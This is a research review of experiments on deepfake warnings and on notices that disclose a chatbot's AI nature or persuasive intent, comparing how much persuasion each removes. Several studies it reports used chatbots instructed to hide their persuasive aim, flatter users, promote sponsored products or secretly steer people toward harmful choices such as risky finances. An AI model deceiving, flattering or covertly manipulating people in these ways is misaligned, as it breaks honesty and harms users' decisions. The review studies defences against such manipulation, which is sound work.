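Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a real video in which Frans Timmermans spoke for the European Commission about its climate programme, the Green Deal. Some then read a fabricated fact-check, a type of harm label, saying either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake. Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. Support for the Green Deal did not differ significantly between the groups at either time.

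In this case, support correlated strongly (0.80) with how urgent people already thought climate change was, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict. But the video, which every group saw, contained only general statements about acting together, so it may have persuaded nobody. Two groups that had seen the same material also differed significantly in how credible they found it, which suggests that some of the differences were due to chance.

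### Videos that people know are fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) used a control group to measure a deepfake's influence in two of its three experiments. Participants watched a secretly filmed conversation in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. The control group saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out by slot machine noise. Some of those who saw the deepfake first read that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short definition of the term. This notice is both a harm label and an AI label.

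Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with zero meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment, with 275 Americans, is the only one of the three that has both a control group and a group that saw the deepfake without a warning. Average ratings were:

- −0.29 in the control group;
- 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning;
- 0.62 after the deepfake with a warning.

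The deepfake therefore raised perceived guilt by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with one, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. This percentage is rough because only 34 people saw the deepfake with a warning. The interval for the remaining 0.91-point effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.6.

The deepfakes still influenced people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake. Those 52 gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and over half of them based a guilty verdict on what the video showed. In the third experiment, the deepfake showed a vegan influencer confessing to having eaten meat. Without a warning, 87.5% of viewers judged from the video that the confession was true. With a warning, 56% did,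 including half of those who accepted that the video was fake.

In the second experiment, some people read only a general notice that deepfakes exist. They were no more likely to think the video was fake, but their guilt ratings were almost as low (0.73) as those of people warned about the specific video. The same notice also lowered guilt ratings for a genuine recording. A general warning can apparently make people cautious about drawing conclusions from a video without changing whether they think it is real.

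Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their fictional set-up could explain some of the video's remaining influence. Carter did not exist outside the experiment, so participants might have treated the video as part of the story they were judging, much as filmgoers call a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. No participants mentioned such confusion when explaining their answers, but the researchers can't rule it out.

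Both researchers also worked on a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which reports two UK experiments with 1,250 people each. In a deepfake podcast clip, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the clip was probably false again reduced but did not eliminate its influence, measured against a group that read about the crash but saw no clip. About half of the effect remained even when a voiceover also described the witness as a convicted fraudster.

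Unlike in the policy experiments, trust and persuasion fell together in this study. In the first experiment, the warning accounted for about 14% of the variation in how reliable people found the clip and 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was. In the second, it accounted for about 6% of each. As with photographs, people who doubt the clip have few other reasons to believe the accusation.

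## The case that warnings about persuasive intent work where AI labels do not

An AI label identifies the source of a message but not the source's aim. That aim matters a great deal in the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they interpret the message differently, for example by treating a shop assistant's compliment as part of a sales pitch. They may then look for flaws in the argument, discount it or walk away. Recognition doesn't always lead to resistance, though, because they may also decide that the offer is a good one.

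If the model is right, an AI label should do little to reduce persuasion, because many AI systems aren't meant to persuade anyone. Disclosing persuasive intent should reduce persuasion more, unless that intent is already obvious.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared the two kinds of notice directly. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each gave their view on one of 60 policies, then talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been persuasive in an earlier study. They told the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

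One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group saw a card and banner with the added statement that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". Their card also named the policy the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Participants had to keep either card open for at least ten seconds.

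Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The AI label's effect was small enough to count as equivalent to no notice in the researchers' test. The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.77 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.36 to 9.19), and the researchers estimated a reduction for all 60 policies.

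The plain label did not lower trust in the chatbot either. It changed people's warmth towards the chatbot by 1.35 points out of 100 and their sense of being manipulated by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, both within the equivalence limits. This differs from the British newspaper-style experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a label lowered trust in an article. The likely reason is that 98–99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, said they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered seeing a label. People reading an article usually can't tell as easily who wrote it.

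Compared with people who saw only the AI label, those who saw the intent disclosure rated the chatbot 5 points colder and 0.62 points more manipulative, and reported arguing against it more in their heads. They were not significantly angrier. They also argued more in the chat, where 15.5% used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7% in the other two groups. Reluctance to admit being persuaded might lower the support people report after reading that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion, but it would not easily explain why they pushed back during the conversation.

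The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure had the effect. People in the unlabelled group also tended to agree that the chatbot had tried to influence them, scoring about 4.6 out of 7, so its aim can't have been a complete surprise. The instruction to hide that aim probably was a surprise, and it may have made the chatbot seem dishonest. If a campaign's chatbot were open about its purpose, there would be no such instruction to disclose, and the notice might reduce persuasion less.

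### Warnings that don't depend on knowing the chatbot's aim

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that could accompany any chatbot in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. This is not quite an intent disclosure, because it does not reveal that the particular chatbot has such instructions. In one of the two experiments, another group also read which position the chatbot would argue for.

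When 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy, the general warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points out of 100 (0.74 to 2.89). When 1,216 others discussed one of 15 political questions, the general warning reduced it by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51) and the more specific one by 3.50 (0.06 to 6.93). Naming the chatbot's position made no significant difference. Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100.

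The evidence that these warnings reduce persuasion is stronger than the evidence that they halve it. Measured in points, the combined reduction was 2.06 (0.73 to 3.40), about a quarter of the estimated 8.42 points that people moved when they saw no warning. The percentage method may overstate the effect, because a topic on which the unwarned group happened to move a lot will show both a larger percentage reduction and a smaller margin of error, and so count for more in the average. The calculation in points may understate the effect, because some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion, and a warning could not have removed that part. The chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

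Warnings about political bias can also reduce persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had links to that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller change (16% to 40%). A milder message that left out Altman reduced persuasion by 23%.

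In DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint, a notice that AI systems may be biased, with no direction specified, had no detectable effect (0.026 points, with a standard error of 0.089). Orchinik and Rand's warning was just as general but did reduce persuasion, perhaps because it described AI as something people can use to manipulate others. The bias notice described a flaw that developers were trying to fix, which gives readers less reason to suspect that anyone is trying to influence them.

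The political messages also had drawbacks. They slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations in the stronger version. And because the chatbot was correcting errors, people who resisted it ended up less accurate.

The largest reduction came from a system that pointed out manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful view, such as that they should take high risks with their money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. The interface then tagged manipulative replies for this group, who could click to see the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. Their beliefs shifted 78% less than those of participants who saw no warnings, and they rated the chatbot as less ethical,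 reliable and well-intentioned. Disclosing the aim can't be credited with the whole reduction, because the system also includes a harm label, and harm labels have lowered belief in misleading images without mentioning anyone's intent.

### Warnings that had little effect

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict they had had with someone they knew. They discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" lowered trust in it and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. So did a version adding that such flattery harms relationships and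 well-being. Neither warning reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the intervals included falls as large as 0.19 and 0.20. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest, so they could not rule out an effect that large. The experiment also had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much the flattery influenced people or how much of that influence the warnings removed.

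*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether disclosing an AI model's intent to persuade changes its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version and by 9.1 among 132 people who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. After adjustment for initial belief, the estimated fall was 1.79 points smaller with the disclosure, with an interval from 6.11 points smaller to 2.48 points larger.

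With groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than about half the effect. Based on the results, Costello and colleagues put the probability that at least half the effect remained at 97% or higher. But a loss of a quarter, similar to the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found, would easily fit the data.

An experiment on shopping gives clearer evidence that a disclosure can fail. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent readers to choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored" and told the chatbot to promote those titles. Without a warning or labels, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, about three times the 20% expected by chance. When people were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products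 were labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, which was not a significant difference.

### When people think they are talking to a person

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in persuasion between people told they would be talking to an AI and people told they would be talking to an "expert", whom they could take for a human. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, which argued against either a conspiracy theory or some other belief that experts reject. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5.

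Only 45% of people in the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The experiment varied who people thought was arguing with them, not what they knew about that party's aim, so it is relevant to intent at most by analogy. It supports the claim that AI labels do little, but it is not evidence against disclosing persuasive intent.

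*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 5.88 points more (2.58 to 9.17) when they thought their partner was a human, such as a communication student. People also found the AI less neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have inflated the difference, although the excluded people's initial beliefs were similar to everyone else's.

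Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, or that they have become warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues' experiment. Either way, an AI label might make a chatbot that poses as a person substantially less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment can't test this, because almost everyone in it already knew they were talking to an AI.

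### Why the results differ

The table compares the warnings by the share of persuasion they removed. The figures for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Costello and colleagues, and Salvi and colleagues are approximate because they come from dividing each change by the effect without a warning. For the shopping experiment, that effect is the rise above the 20% expected by chance.

| Experiment | What people learned | Subject | Persuasion removed |
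|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | The chatbot's tactics and hidden aims, during the chat | Personal advice | 78% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its aim, its instructions and its order to hide the aim | Policies | 54% (35% to 73%) |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be used to persuade and may select its evidence | Political attitudes | 48% (37% to 60%), or about a quarter in points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It leans towards the opposing party | Economic misconceptions | 28% (16% to 40%) |
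| Costello and colleagues | It will try to change their minds | Conspiracy theories | 16% (−23% to 56%) |
| Salvi and colleagues | It will promote certain products | Choice of book | 14% (−3% to 30%) |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from imprecise estimates. The interval for conspiracy theories is wide enough to overlap with the one for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policies, but the shopping result clearly differs from theirs.

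Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently from political attitudes. *Just the Facts* gives a reason to expect a weaker effect on factual beliefs. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. If evidence produces most of the change in belief, knowing the AI's aim gives people little reason to reject it. Attitudes to a policy also depend on which considerations someone weighs, so a person who suspects that a chatbot has left out the other side has good reason to be less persuaded. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings reduced the correction of factual errors, so the distinction between beliefs and attitudes can't explain all the results. Their topics were politically charged, which may have made warnings about party bias unusually effective.

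The wording of the warnings fits the pattern better. The warnings with the largest effects said that the chatbot was hiding its goal, selecting its evidence or using manipulative tactics, which gave people a reason to distrust what it told them. Participants in the conspiracy experiment were told only that the AI would try to change their minds, which they would have discovered anyway once it began arguing with them. Shoppers learned that some books were sponsored, but a sponsored book can still be a good read. Many also seem not to have taken the information in, since on average they identified the promoted books with only 35% accuracy. This explanation is untested, because no experiment has compared a bare statement of intent with one that adds a reason for distrust.

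The shopping experiment also differs from the others because it measured a real choice, while most of the evidence for warnings comes from self-reported opinions. If some people who read a warning merely became reluctant to admit that they had changed their minds, the warning would affect their choices less than their reported opinions. Orchinik and Rand included a decision about a $100 donation in their housing experiment, but combined it with four survey questions in the main result.

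Flattery may be harder to resist than argument, because people who suspect an argument can look for a counterargument but have little to dispute when a chatbot tells them they behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that their warnings did not reduce people's feeling of being understood, and flattery may work through that feeling. They also suggest that people may accept that flattery misleads others without believing it is misleading them.

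### Using intent warnings outside experiments

People in these experiments saw a warning once or during a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their warning may become less effective as users get used to it. Smith and colleagues interviewed people who had tried an early version of their interface. Some thought repeated warnings could become a burden, and most ignored a panel with a running list of the chatbot's tactics. The final version interrupts users only once.

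Paid participants are also more attentive to a notice than most users would be. Even after seeing the card for at least ten seconds, only 79% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent-disclosure group could recall it correctly. But their participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, while a voter who learns that a campaign's chatbot is meant to change their mind can close the window. If many did so, the disclosure would reduce persuasion more than in the experiment.

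Campaigns would have a reason to avoid honest disclosure, because people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more in favour of penalising it. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose a chatbot's purpose, and a purpose notice would depend on what the organisation running it chose to report. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

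Software cannot yet reliably identify a chatbot's persuasive tactics without that cooperation. Smith and colleagues' interface relied on a plan that the chatbot recorded before each reply. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's avoids this problem because a platform or school can give it without knowing what any particular chatbot is for. But it would accompany honest chatbots as well as manipulative ones, and no one has yet tested whether it also makes people resist accurate corrections.
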